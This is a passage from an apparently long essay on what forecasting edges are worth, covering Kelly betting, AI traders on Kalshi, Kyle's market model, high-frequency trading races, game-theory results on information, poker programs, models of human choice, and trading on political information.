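In a race with twelve horses, two percentage points correspond to a growth rate of almost 5% per race under Kelly's formula, if the track kept nothing. A bettor would need an edge of about 15 points to get the same growth from even bets. The track's cut takes away much of this growth, since anyone who simply follows the public loses 17% on average. But Benter could wait for horses, like C, on which the public was wrong by more than the cut, and Hong Kong's races gave him many chances.

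His own bets also reduced his winnings. Under this system of betting, every dollar on a horse lowers what that horse pays. The table continues the invented example with $1 million already in the pool and a true chance of 29% for horse C:

| Amount bet on horse C | Expected profit per dollar | Expected total profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 16 cents | $1,600 |
| $25,000 | 10 cents | $2,400 |
| $50,000 | 1 cent | $550 |
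| $60,000 | −2 cents | −$1,100 |

The most profitable bet is about $25,000, whether the bettor has $400,000 or $400 million. Benter could earn so much in Hong Kong partly because its residents bet more per person than people anywhere else in the world, which made the pools unusually large.

### AI traders on Kalshi and in shares

In 2026, Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi. Hürriyet Daily News names him as the trader, and the Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. His money grew about 55,000-fold, doubling nearly 16 times, or about once every two weeks.

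That growth did not necessarily require a huge edge. With an edge of 13 points, the typical difference between superforecasters and market prices on ForecastBench, a bettor can double her money in about 20 even-money bets. To match Summer, she would need to make a little over 300 bets one after another, or about three every two days. That would be possible with contracts that pay out quickly, but she would have to risk about a quarter of her money each time. Neither newspaper describes Summer's trades, so he may well have bet quite differently.

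Alexander, who met Summer at a conference, asked whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again. Summer said no, because Kalshi had only so much easy money and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar systems were also arriving. Alexander explains that a person may spend hours finding and analysing a wrong price, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can look for such errors in hundreds of markets a week, so it can cover far more markets than a human trader, but it can't profitably bet more in each one.

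The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000. That is a good return for about three months, but it amounts to only $6,000 and is weak evidence of skill. If the value of such a portfolio typically varied by 10% over three months, a trader with no edge would have about a 27% chance of doing at least as well.

The company also told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25%. It used a market-neutral portfolio, in which bets on some shares and against others cancel out movements in the whole market. Success there would matter much more than on Kalshi, because the stock market is far larger. Alexander believes the claim but concedes that the result could be luck, and nobody has published an independent audit.

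Start-ups also have a business reason to publicise good results, and many sell their forecasts (Alexander paid $8 for one). A firm whose forecasts could earn billions in the stock market would do better to keep them private, as Renaissance does. Selling forecasts is therefore a reason to doubt that any of these start-ups has such an edge yet, though some may have one but lack the capital or trading expertise to use it.

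### Luck and the records that nobody hears about

Records like Summer's and Medallion's became famous because they were exceptional. Judging a strategy only by the people who succeeded with it is an error called survivorship bias, because it leaves out those who failed, closed their accounts and attracted no attention.

A Kalshi gambler with no edge could turn $35 into $1.94 million by luck. If she bets at fair prices and stops only when she reaches that sum or has nothing left, her chance of success is 35 divided by 1.94 million, or about 1 in 55,000, however she divides up the bets. If a million people tried it, about 18 would succeed. Hürriyet Daily News reports that millions of Americans use Kalshi and Polymarket, so the return alone cannot prove that Summer had an edge.

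Luck is still probably not the main explanation. Few users would risk all their winnings again and again, and fees make success less likely than the calculation suggests. There is also separate evidence that Preseen's forecasts are good. One of its bots scored about as well as the best professionals on the questions it answered in FutureEval's spring tournament, but it had dropped to about 40th place partway through the summer Metaculus Cup. Summer's system may well have had a much smaller edge than his return suggests.

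The claims about shares need a similar allowance. Suppose that twenty start-ups have no edge and that their yearly results typically vary by 15 percentage points. We would expect the luckiest to beat the market by about 28 points. A journalist who spoke only to that company could easily conclude from its true account that the technology worked. Judging the technology would require the results of all twenty companies over several years.

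Luck cannot plausibly explain Medallion's record. Before fees, the fund broke even in one of its 31 years and made money in all the others, with returns far above the market's. Survivorship still matters when using Medallion to estimate what a small edge will earn, because Whyte notes that other quantitative funds tried to copy its returns and failed. Cornell and the other people Whyte interviewed could not name one that had done as well for as long. Medallion's team had a rare combination of forecasts, cheap trading, cheap borrowing and secrecy, and most groups with a similar forecasting edge would earn much less.

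### How trading gives information away

Even in a market without pools of bets, a well-informed trader's orders push the price towards her forecast. The economist Albert Kyle explained why in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). His model has three kinds of participant:

- an informed trader, who knows what an asset is really worth;
- uninformed traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash;
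- market makers, who set the price and fill everyone's orders.

The market makers see only the total of all orders. If there are more buyers than sellers, they cannot tell whether the informed trader is buying or the uninformed traders happen to want the asset that day. They protect themselves by raising the price in proportion to the total, by an amount λ for each unit. If the asset is worth *v*, the current price is *p*₀ and the informed trader buys *x* units, her expected profit is

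*x*(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*).

Her expected profit is highest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/(2λ), so she stops buying when she expects her orders to have moved the price halfway to the true value. A larger order would earn her less on every unit.

The size of λ depends on how well she can hide. Let σ_v be the typical difference between the true value and the price, and σ_u the typical size of the uninformed traders' combined order. Kyle shows that market makers who just break even will set λ = σ_v/(2σ_u), and that the informed trader's average profit is

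½ × σ_v × σ_u.

Suppose a forecaster's probabilities typically differ from contract prices by 7 percentage points, the figure for the AIA Forecaster blend in heavily traded markets. If uninformed orders typically amount to 10,000 contracts that pay $1 each, she earns about ½ × $0.07 × 10,000 = $350 per market. She would need nearly 3,000 such markets to make a million dollars. Real contracts don't meet all of Kyle's assumptions, so these figures only indicate the rough scale of her profit.

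In Kyle's model, a trader's profit does not depend on her wealth. A trader with $10 million earns the same $350 as one with $10,000, provided both can afford the order. Kelly's formula assumes that a bettor can always stake more as she grows richer, which is roughly true while her bets are tiny compared with the market. Once they are no longer tiny, Kyle's model applies, and she earns a similar amount each year instead of a similar percentage, much as Medallion did after 2010.

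An informed trader can earn more by trading slowly. In the continuous-trading version of Kyle's model, she splits her order into many small pieces and earns twice as much as in a single round. By the end, however, the price reflects everything she knew. The strategy also works only if nobody else discovers the same information in the meantime.

In Kyle's model, uninformed trading is both the informed trader's source of profit and her cover, because market makers recoup from uninformed traders what they lose to her. The Hong Kong Jockey Club reduced that cover when it began colour-coding its odds boards to show large swings in the betting, which revealed the horses that professional syndicates were backing. Other bettors could then follow the syndicates without a model of their own. Cover may increase in a crisis, when many people have to sell quickly. Medallion's highest return before fees,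 152%, came in 2008, which fits Kyle's model, though a single year is not enough to confirm it.

### When rivals have the same forecasts

A trader loses most of her profit if others reach the same conclusions. Kyle's algebra also works for several traders who all know the true value and compete in a single round:

| Number of informed traders | Their combined profit, compared with a lone trader's | Profit of each |
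|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 47% |
| 5 | 75% | 15% |
| 10 | 57% | 6% |

When ten informed traders have the same forecast, their combined profit is less than half below what a lone trader would earn, but each earns only 6% of that amount. Profits fall less if their forecasts differ. AI forecasters built on the same few language models may agree more often than human traders do, which would bring their profits closer to the figures in the table.

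Stock-market research shows a similar effect when a strategy becomes public. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff examined 97 company characteristics that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. Compared with profits in the original studies' data, profits from trading on these characteristics were 26% lower between the end of the data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original data would thus have earned 7.4% a year until publication and 4.2% after it.

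The 26% fall happened before most investors could have read the study, so it probably reflects luck in the original data. McLean and Pontiff attribute the rest mainly to investors who learned of the strategy and traded on it. Profits fell less among shares that were costly or risky to trade, as one would expect if competition was the cause. But the finding may not apply everywhere, as Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States.

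Benter voluntarily disclosed some of his methods in a report, which became a manual for other gamblers, and in talks at universities. The Jockey Club published large amounts of technical data that made it easier to build a rival model, and new syndicates formed. AI forecasting may spread faster than horse-racing models or share-trading strategies did, because companies already sell access to it for a few dollars.

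### Races for a tiny lead

In high-frequency trading, a very small speed advantage can be valuable because only the first to act gains anything. Suppose news raises the value of a share from £10.00 to £10.01 while someone's offer to sell at £10.00 is still on the exchange. Several firms' computers send orders to buy at the old price, and the seller's computer sends a message to cancel the offer. Whichever message arrives first succeeds, even if it is only a millionth of a second ahead.

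Ordinary market data record only the winners of trading races. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained the London Stock Exchange's message records, which also include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second and accounted for about 20% of all trading. Six firms had more than 80% of the wins and losses.

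The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). But each of the hundred shares in the index had about one race a minute, which adds up to roughly 50,000 races a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Medallion alone earned more than that in every year from 2010 to 2018, and the fast firms have to split the $5 billion among themselves and pay for their equipment.

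In these races, a firm that is always slightly faster than its rivals can win nearly everything, and a bigger lead adds nothing. An AI forecaster might have a similar advantage if it understood a news report seconds before other traders and bought the mispriced contracts first. It could profit even if its rivals would have reached the same probability a minute later, but it would lose that income as soon as a competitor became slightly faster.

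### Who is left to lose money

To profit, an informed trader needs other people to bet at worse prices. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found that traders who accept someone else's offer lose much more on average than those who post offers. Since cheap contracts there tend to be overpriced, a forecasting system can profit by offering them to people who like long shots, even if its forecasts are no better than those of other professionals.

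Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other co-founder, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems would soon dominate prediction markets and that ordinary investors without expensive tools might no longer be able to profit there. He sells such a system, so he has an interest in making that claim. If he is right and ordinary investors leave, the AI traders will mostly be betting against each other. In Kyle's model, halving the typical size of uninformed orders halves the informed trader's profit, even if her forecasts are just as good.

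## Predicting rivals who can adapt

Unlike the weather, a rival can choose at random, hide their intentions, or drop a habit once it starts to hurt them. A forecasting edge is therefore usually worth less against a rival than its accuracy suggests, and using the edge can eliminate it by prompting the rival to change.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the simplest contest of this kind. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. The forecaster wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If she predicts her rival's choice with 55% accuracy, she wins an average of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 a round. Over 100 rounds, that adds up to an average of 10, with about an 82% chance of being ahead.

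Her rival can stop this by tossing a coin. Each of her choices then wins half the time, so even the best forecaster earns nothing on average. Game theorists call choosing at random in fixed proportions a mixed strategy. When both players toss coins, they are in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

People are bad at making random choices without a tool such as a coin. In the 1950s the engineer David Hagelbarger built a machine at Bell Labs that looked for patterns in its human opponents' choices. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%.

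A rival who keeps losing may eventually suspect that he is predictable. Suppose he switches to a coin once his losses are three standard deviations worse than an even game would produce:

| Forecaster's accuracy | Rounds until the rival switches | Her winnings by then |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 2,500 | 150 |
| 55% | 900 | 90 |
| 64% | 115 | 32 |

The most accurate forecaster wins the least in total because her rival notices her advantage soonest. If the contest is long enough, she can do better by losing some rounds on purpose. Few real rivals run the statistical test assumed here, and many will notice much later or be tipped off much sooner. But a small edge can still last longer than a large one because it is harder to detect.

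### When it hurts to be well informed

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, extra information cannot hurt the player who has it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021) prove this for a broad class of such games in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*. Each of these games has a value, the average payoff a player can guarantee herself however well her rival plays. Extra information gives her new strategies and takes none away, since she can always ignore it. The payoff she can guarantee cannot fall, but it may stay the same, as it does against the coin-tossing rival.

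Most real contests are not zero-sum. Two firms in a price war can both lose money, and two countries can both lose from a war. In such games, a player can suffer because others know she is well informed. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example from Bassan and colleagues in which two players bet on whether a card is red or black. Player 1 announces a guess, and then player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

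| Who knows the colour | Player 2's best guess | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The opposite of player 1's | $3 on average | $3 on average |
| Player 1, secretly | The opposite of player 1's | $6 | $0 |
| Player 1, and player 2 is aware of it | The same as player 1's | $2 | $2 |
| Both players | The true colour | $2 | $2 |

The second and third rows extend the published example to separate the effect of player 1's knowledge from the effect of player 2 knowing she has it. Secret knowledge doubles player 1's payoff. If player 2 finds out, he copies her, and she would have been better off knowing nothing. She could promise to ignore what she knows and guess at random, but he would have no reason to believe her.

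Perfect foresight of a rival's move can also give the rival an advantage. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) discusses two manufacturers of the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one firm can foresee the other's output, and the other firm knows this. The other firm commits to 6 units, because it can count on its rival to cut back. The firm with foresight then does best by making 3 units, which earns it 9.

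This harm disappears if the information stays secret. Neyman (1991) argued in *The positive value of information* that the usual examples compare two different games. If both situations are treated as parts of one larger game, he argued, a player cannot be worse off when only that player's information improves. Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, explain that his point concerns information that rivals are unaware of. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, also identify a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. For example, two boats searching for the same survivor have no reason to hide a good forecast of the currents from each other.

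The owner of a forecasting system can profit from it without taking part in the contest. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study an outsider, the "maven", who can manipulate a game by choosing what to tell the players. In the card game, a maven who knows the colour could sell it secretly to player 1 for up to $3. He could also charge each player up to $1 for not announcing it to both.

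### Information that can be used only once

A player who acts on a secret may reveal it. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information*, tested how well people handle this problem. In one of their games, a coin toss decides which of two payoff tables applies, and only the first player learns the result. He scores 10 points in one table if he plays Top and his opponent plays Left, and in the other if he plays Bottom and his opponent plays Right. Otherwise, the opponent gets the 10 points. The same table applies in every round, and the opponent sees each move.

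If there is only one round, the informed player should simply play the row that can win. His opponent has to guess, so he averages 5 points, compared with 2.5 if he knew nothing. But if he does this in the first of several rounds, his opponent works out which table applies and he scores nothing from then on. With two or three rounds, his best plan is to play at random until the last round and use his information only then. The table compares the best average score per round with what people achieved in the laboratory:

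| Number of rounds | Best possible average with the secret | Informed players' average | Average of players who were not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.62 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.53 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.21 | 3.09 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 3.07 | 2.65 | 2.10 |

In theory, knowing the secret adds 2.5 points in total if the game lasts one, two or three rounds, and about 2.85 if it lasts five. Repetition makes a small edge valuable in betting, but it adds little here. In the laboratory, the informed players revealed more than they should have, but they still scored better than the uninformed ones in games of every length.

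Secrecy is not always worthwhile. In another of Jacquemet and Koessler's games, the opponent can do little about the secret even after learning it, so the informed player should use it at once. His best average payoff falls only from 5 to 4.2 over five rounds.

A forecasting system can produce a new forecast for every round, so its owner mainly needs to hide that the system exists and works. A rival who learns this can start to randomise or plan more secretly, and all later forecasts may then lose value.

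### Oil leases

Between 1959 and 1969 the US government auctioned offshore leases next to tracts where companies had already found oil or gas. Firms submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder won the lease and paid what it had bid. Firms that owned a neighbouring tract had learned about the deposit from their own wells. Other firms relied on seismic surveys and whatever production they could observe next door. Hendricks and Porter, in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, compared how the two groups did on 114 of these leases.

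Firms with a neighbouring tract won 62% of the leases they bid for and kept about 44% of the value as profit, compared with 23% for the average winner in areas where nobody had drilled yet. Firms without a neighbouring tract made roughly zero profit on average. They made money on leases that a neighbour had also bid for and lost money on leases that no neighbour had bid for.

The outsiders had to be unpredictable to do even that well. Suppose a tract is equally likely to contain $10 million of oil or nothing, and the neighbour knows which. If an outsider always bids $4 million, the neighbour bids slightly more when there is oil and doesn't bid when there isn't, so the outsider wins only empty tracts. If outsiders never bid, the neighbour gets the oil for the minimum price.

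In equilibrium, with no minimum price, the outsider stays away half the time and otherwise bids a random amount up to $5 million. The neighbour then has to bid seriously. The tract is worth $5 million on average, of which the neighbour keeps $2.5 million and the government gets the rest, while the outsider breaks even. In this example, randomising halves the profit from having better information but does not eliminate it, because the outsider cannot change whether there is oil in the ground.

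The neighbours also seem to have avoided competing with each other. Of the 114 leases, 74 had more than one neighbour, but fewer than a quarter of those received bids from more than one neighbour. Hendricks and Porter point out that competition between equally informed neighbours should have eliminated most or all of their extra profit. A group with the only good forecasting system would be like a tract's only neighbour. If two groups had good systems, they would have to collude to keep their extra profit, and collusion is usually illegal.

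### Stealing signs in baseball

In baseball, the pitcher tries to surprise the batter, and the catcher uses secret hand signs to tell the pitcher what to throw. The Houston Astros, who won the World Series in 2017, filmed opposing catchers' signs during that season, decoded them and told their batters what was coming by banging on a rubbish bin.

Chernulich, Gauriot and Wooders (2026), in *The Value of Strategic Unpredictability*, describe each pitch as a game similar to matching pennies. The pitcher throws a fastball or a slower pitch, and the batter prepares for one or the other. Their example gives the batter these chances of reaching base:

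| Pitch | Batter prepared for a fastball | Batter prepared for a slower pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Fastball | 30.0% | 23.7% |
| Slower pitch | 22.5% | 30.2% |

If the pitcher throws fastballs 55.3% of the time at random, the batter reaches base 26.6% of the time whichever pitch he prepares for. If the batter always knows which pitch is coming, he reaches base 30.1% of the time, an increase of only about 3.5 percentage points.

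A forecast would be worth much less than certain knowledge. Suppose a batter could predict pitches with a 13-point edge, like the superforecasters' edge over market prices. He would put the chance of a fastball at about 68% half the time and about 42% the other half. If those probabilities were right, he would reach base 0.9 percentage points more often, about a quarter of the gain from certain knowledge. A wrong signal would hurt him as much as a correct one would help, so a signal that was right only half the time would be worthless.

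Chernulich and colleagues chose the figures in this example to match their estimate of what the Astros gained. Using data from 2014 to 2017, they estimate that cheating raised the share of turns in which Astros batters reached base by 3.46 percentage points, or 13%. They calculate that this won the team 19 extra games out of 162, and that buying as many wins with better players would have cost $32.3 million. They call their batting estimate conservative because the data also include turns in which batters had no help.

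Other researchers found little or no benefit. According to Gies Business' *Research on Houston Astros scandal* (2024), Downs, Somaya and Mahoney compared the team's batting at home, where the camera was, with its batting away, and found that home advantage did not grow while the Astros were cheating. Duke Today's *Did Cheating Actually Help Houston Astros Win World Series* (2020) reports that two psychologists, Krenzer and Splan, found little or no surge in hits or runs in the games with cheating, and that most of the team's hitters did better away.

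The disagreement is largely about the away games. Chernulich and colleagues found that the Astros' batting improved both at home and away. They also note reports that the team used claps, whistles and possibly electronic devices. If the team cheated everywhere, comparing home and away games would miss the effect. If it cheated only at home, the improvement away must have had other causes, which probably raised the home figures too. The Astros won 84 games in 2016 and 101 in 2017, so 19 extra wins from cheating would be more than their entire improvement. That seems too many for a team that had also signed several good players.

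The evidence on individual pitches is more convincing. *Bang the Can Slowly* (2020), by Elmore and Matthews, found that stolen signs reduced the odds that an Astros batter would swing by about 27%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 38%. The ball also left the bat faster when batters hit it after a bang. But Arthur (2020), in *The banging scheme hurt the Astros as much as it helped them*, found that the signals helped a lot only when they were accurate, and that the errors cancelled out the benefit.

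Gies Business gives some reasons why such good information might have won so little. Some opponents learned of the scheme and took precautions. Listening for a bang may also have distracted batters, who have a fraction of a second to decide whether to swing. A forecasting system could similarly distract anyone who has to act quickly, such as a pilot or a negotiator, if its advice interrupts a well-practised routine.

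### Midway and Ultra

In spring 1942 American codebreakers in Hawaii were reading parts of the Japanese navy's messages. The messages mentioned an attack on a place code-named AF, which the codebreakers believed was Midway, a small American base in the Pacific. To check, they had Midway report by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards a Japanese message said AF was short of water.

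Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet, could now position his three aircraft carriers to surprise the Japanese. His intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, predicted when and from which direction the Japanese force would appear, and Nimitz later said that Layton had been off by only five minutes, five degrees and five miles. On 4 June the Americans sank four Japanese carriers and lost one of their own.

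Even though they knew the Japanese plan, the Americans could have lost the battle with slightly worse luck. The first American torpedo squadrons to find the Japanese carriers lost nearly all their aircraft without scoring a hit. The dive-bombers that destroyed three of the carriers happened to arrive while the Japanese fighters were busy elsewhere.

Decoded orders are much more reliable than any forecast. A forecaster without the messages might have given Midway a 40% chance of being the next target and Alaska or Hawaii smaller chances, and Nimitz could hardly have risked all his available carriers on those odds. The value of decoded orders in cases like Midway is therefore an upper limit on what a forecast of the same move could have been worth. That limit doesn't apply to forecasts of things that never appear in an order, such as how long a government will keep fighting.

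The Japanese also had little chance to adapt. A fleet cannot choose at random each morning which island to attack, because a large operation takes weeks to prepare and its parts depend on each other. Big organisations may therefore be easier to exploit than a poker player, provided they do not discover the leak in time.

The Allies went to great trouble to prevent such discoveries. Ultra was the British name for intelligence from high-level enemy messages, including those the Germans encrypted with their Enigma machines. When decoded messages revealed the route of a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over the convoy before they attacked, so that its crews would assume the aircraft had found them. Few commanders were allowed to know about Ultra, and those who did were not supposed to act on it without a plausible alternative source.

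This secrecy forced the Allies to delay or give up some attacks for which they had no cover story, but losing the source would have hurt them more. In February 1942 German submarines in the Atlantic began to use an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and the British could not read their messages regularly again until December. The Germans had made the change as a general precaution, which shows that a rival can shut off a source of information without ever finding out that it exists.

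A secret forecasting system would be easier to hide in some ways. An attack based on a forecast looks like a lucky guess, and the forecaster's mistakes make her successes less suspicious. She also leaves no intercepted message for a spy to find. But she would still have to choose between using her advantage and protecting it.

### Safe play and exploitation in poker

Poker programs have to decide how far to trust a prediction about an opponent. Suppose a player of matching pennies seems to choose heads 55% of the time. The forecaster can respond by choosing heads more often herself, but this makes her predictable too:

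| How often she chooses heads | Her gain per round if his habit continues | Her loss per round if he learns to exploit her |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

At every level, the possible loss is ten times the gain, so she should exploit his habit only if she is more than about 91% sure he has not already adapted. Varying her choices with a new forecast each round would make her harder to exploit, but only if he could not predict the forecasts.

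The most successful poker programs have mostly used strategies that are hard to exploit. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It was designed to play close to a Nash equilibrium, not to exploit the professionals' individual habits. Each night it computed better replies to the bets they had used to probe it for weaknesses. Its successor Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, did not adapt to its opponents at all.

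An equilibrium strategy only breaks even in matching pennies, but it can win a lot at poker. Against a player who chooses by tossing a coin, heads and tails do equally well, so an opponent cannot make a mistake. Poker players can make mistakes, such as paying too much to see the next card, and these lose money against an equilibrium strategy even if nobody predicted them. A player with an equilibrium strategy therefore needs forecasts less than one might expect.

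Researchers have also looked for compromises between exploiting an opponent and guarding against him. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling had a poker program assume that its opponent would follow a predicted pattern with some probability and otherwise play as well as possible against the program. The resulting strategies won slightly less from exploitation but were much harder to exploit. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that a program can exploit an opponent without any expected loss overall if it risks only what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes, not what it has won by luck. In matching pennies no mistakes are possible, so exploitation is never completely safe.

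A group with a small forecasting edge could follow the same principle by starting from a plan that works tolerably well whatever the rival does. It would limit any departure from that plan so that it could bear the loss if its forecast of the rival were wrong.

### Models that predict human choices

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on more than 90,000 decisions they had collected from over 2,400 simple two-player games. The network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour did. It also showed that people reason less well about their opponents in more complicated games, which suggests that complexity creates patterns a forecaster could exploit.

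In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) built a more general model, Centaur, by training a Llama language model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They tested it on people whose choices were not in the training data. On average, Centaur gave the choices these people made about 14% more probability than did models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. For a rival with two moves that would otherwise seem equally likely, that would mean giving the right one 57% instead of 50%.

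The participants in these experiments had no reason to make themselves hard for the model to predict. Nobody was using its forecasts to take their money, and the players in Zhu's games got no feedback to learn from. The results show that people have exploitable habits, but not how long those habits would last in a high-stakes contest. A general who has lost two battles to an enemy who seemed to anticipate his moves would probably change his behavior more than an experimental subject does.

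Predicting a move is also easier than making good use of the prediction. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025), GPT-4, now an old model, played a game in which two players do best by taking turns getting their preferred option. After a few rounds, GPT-4 could predict when asked that the other player was alternating, but it kept choosing its own preferred option until the researchers told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

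Models of human behaviour may become less useful as more people let AI systems make decisions for them. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on economic games, it predicted 64% of people's choices but only 35% of an artificial player's. An AI adviser can also give its user random numbers, which removes the human weakness that Hagelbarger's machine exploited.

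## Predicting political outcomes

A political forecast can help someone make money by betting on the outcome or decide where to act to change it. Both uses are hard to repeat, because important political contests are few and large. The United States, for example, elects a president once every four years. A bettor with a 13-point edge needs about 20 even-money bets to double her money, which would take about 80 years if she bet only once per presidential election.

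Many political contests are also winner-take-all. A company that attracts 49% of customers still has a large business, while a candidate with 49% of the vote in a two-way race gets nothing. One swing in national opinion can decide many legislative seats together, so a legislature with hundreds of seats offers fewer independent chances to win than its size suggests. A party that loses an election usually waits years for another try.

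### Share prices and secret coups

During the Cold War the CIA helped overthrow several governments that had seized foreign companies' property. The companies stood to get it back, so anyone who knew of a planned coup could profit by buying their shares. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, looked for signs that people did. They used declassified documents to date 22 secret events in plots against the governments of Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. Most were decisions to approve or fund a coup. A few made a coup less likely, so the affected shares should have fallen afterwards.

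By their estimate, a company whose seized assets equalled its whole market value would have gained 9.4% more than expected within four days of an approval, and over 13% within sixteen days. Real companies had lost less, so they gained less:

| Company | Country | Seized assets as a share of its value | Extra gain in four days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Minière | Congo | 34% | 7.6% |
| United Fruit | Guatemala | 15% | 2.4% |
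| Anglo-Iranian Oil | Iran | 31% | 2.3% |
| Average company in the sample | All five | 18% | 1.6% |

The price rises are unlikely to be a coincidence. When Dube and colleagues shifted the dates by 5 to 40 days in either direction, they found no significant effect. Prices also rose after approvals of coups that the plotters later cancelled, so traders were not just reacting to signs of an imminent attack. Cuba was an exception, with virtually no effect. Either so many people knew of the American plans that an approval was no longer news, or traders doubted that an invasion would succeed.

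The gains almost certainly came from trading on secret information, although nobody knows who the traders were. Officials had close ties to the companies. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had sat on United Fruit's board. An outsider could hardly have worked out from the newspapers when Washington approved the plan against Guatemala, even if she had guessed that it would act. She might also have bought too late, because in the four successful coups about three quarters of the total gain in share prices followed the secret approvals and only a quarter came with the coup itself.

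### Lobbyists and lawmakers

Hedge funds can get political information by hiring lobbyists, many of whom are former legislators. In *Capitalizing on Capitol Hill*, Huang (2016) describes a study with Meng Gao of hedge funds' shareholdings from 1999 to 2012. Funds with connections to lobbyists beat market benchmarks by 0.56 to 0.93 percentage points a month on politically sensitive shares, or roughly 7% to 12% a year. If these funds were simply better at picking stocks, they would have had a similar advantage on their other shares, but they did not.

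Huang gives an example of how valuable such information can be. On 15 November 2005, shares in USG, a building-materials company facing asbestos lawsuits, rose almost 5% on twice the normal trading volume, although there was no news about the company. The next day the Senate majority leader announced a plan for a $140 billion fund to relieve such companies of their liabilities.

Much of the funds' gain probably came from secret facts, but a lobbyist can also sell judgment, for instance by explaining why a bill is likely to die in committee. The journal version of *Capitalizing on Capitol Hill* reports that the funds' advantage fell significantly after the STOCK Act of April 2012, which made it legally riskier to trade on secrets from Congress. The law did not discourage trading on good judgment, so the fall suggests that secrets mattered. However, the data end in 2012, less than a year after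 the law passed.

A working paper on share trades by members of Congress, *“Captain Gains” on Capitol Hill*, separates judgment from access more clearly, because it follows the same people before and after a promotion. Lawmakers who later became leaders did about as well as similar colleagues before their promotion, but beat them by 47 percentage points a year after it. Their judgment is unlikely to have improved that much with the promotion, and the paper attributes the gain to corporate access and political influence. Leaders sold shares before regulators acted and bought shares in firms that received more government contracts, so some may have helped to cause the events they profited from.

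### A trader with his own polls

A French trader known as Théo won tens of millions of dollars on Polymarket by betting that Donald Trump would win the 2024 presidential election. He believed ordinary polls understated Trump's support. Quartz's *The Polymarket 'Trump Whale' made almost $50 million betting on the election* reports that he relied on polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. These showed less support for Kamala Harris than polls that asked people about their own vote. He then commissioned surveys from a major pollster and found the results overwhelmingly favourable to Trump.

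Estimates of his profit rose as analysts linked more accounts to him. Bloomberg's *Polymarket’s French Whale Scores a $48 Million Trump Jackpot* (2024) counted four accounts. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, later reported an estimate of nearly $79 million from nine accounts. He had staked more than $30 million of his own money, according to Entrepreneur.

Théo's advantage came from judgment and from private data he had paid for. Nobody could have leaked him the result, because nobody knew it. But one election is weak evidence of how good his judgment was. Suppose his contracts cost 50 cents, and there was an even chance beforehand that his method was worthless. With a worthless method he would win 50% of the time, and with a sound one perhaps 70%. His win would then raise the chance that the method was sound from 50% to only 58%. He also won bets on the popular vote and on Pennsylvania,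 Michigan and Wisconsin, but a single polling error could have made all of them win, so they add little evidence.

The presidential market was also unusually large, with users around the world wagering $3.2 billion on whether Trump or Harris would win, according to Quartz. Lake (2024) reports in *A mystery Polymarket trader bet major money that Trump would win* that Théo's purchases dramatically raised Trump's odds even in a market of that size, which would have made his later bets more expensive. Few political questions attract enough money for anyone to repeat his profit.

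### Bets on secret operations

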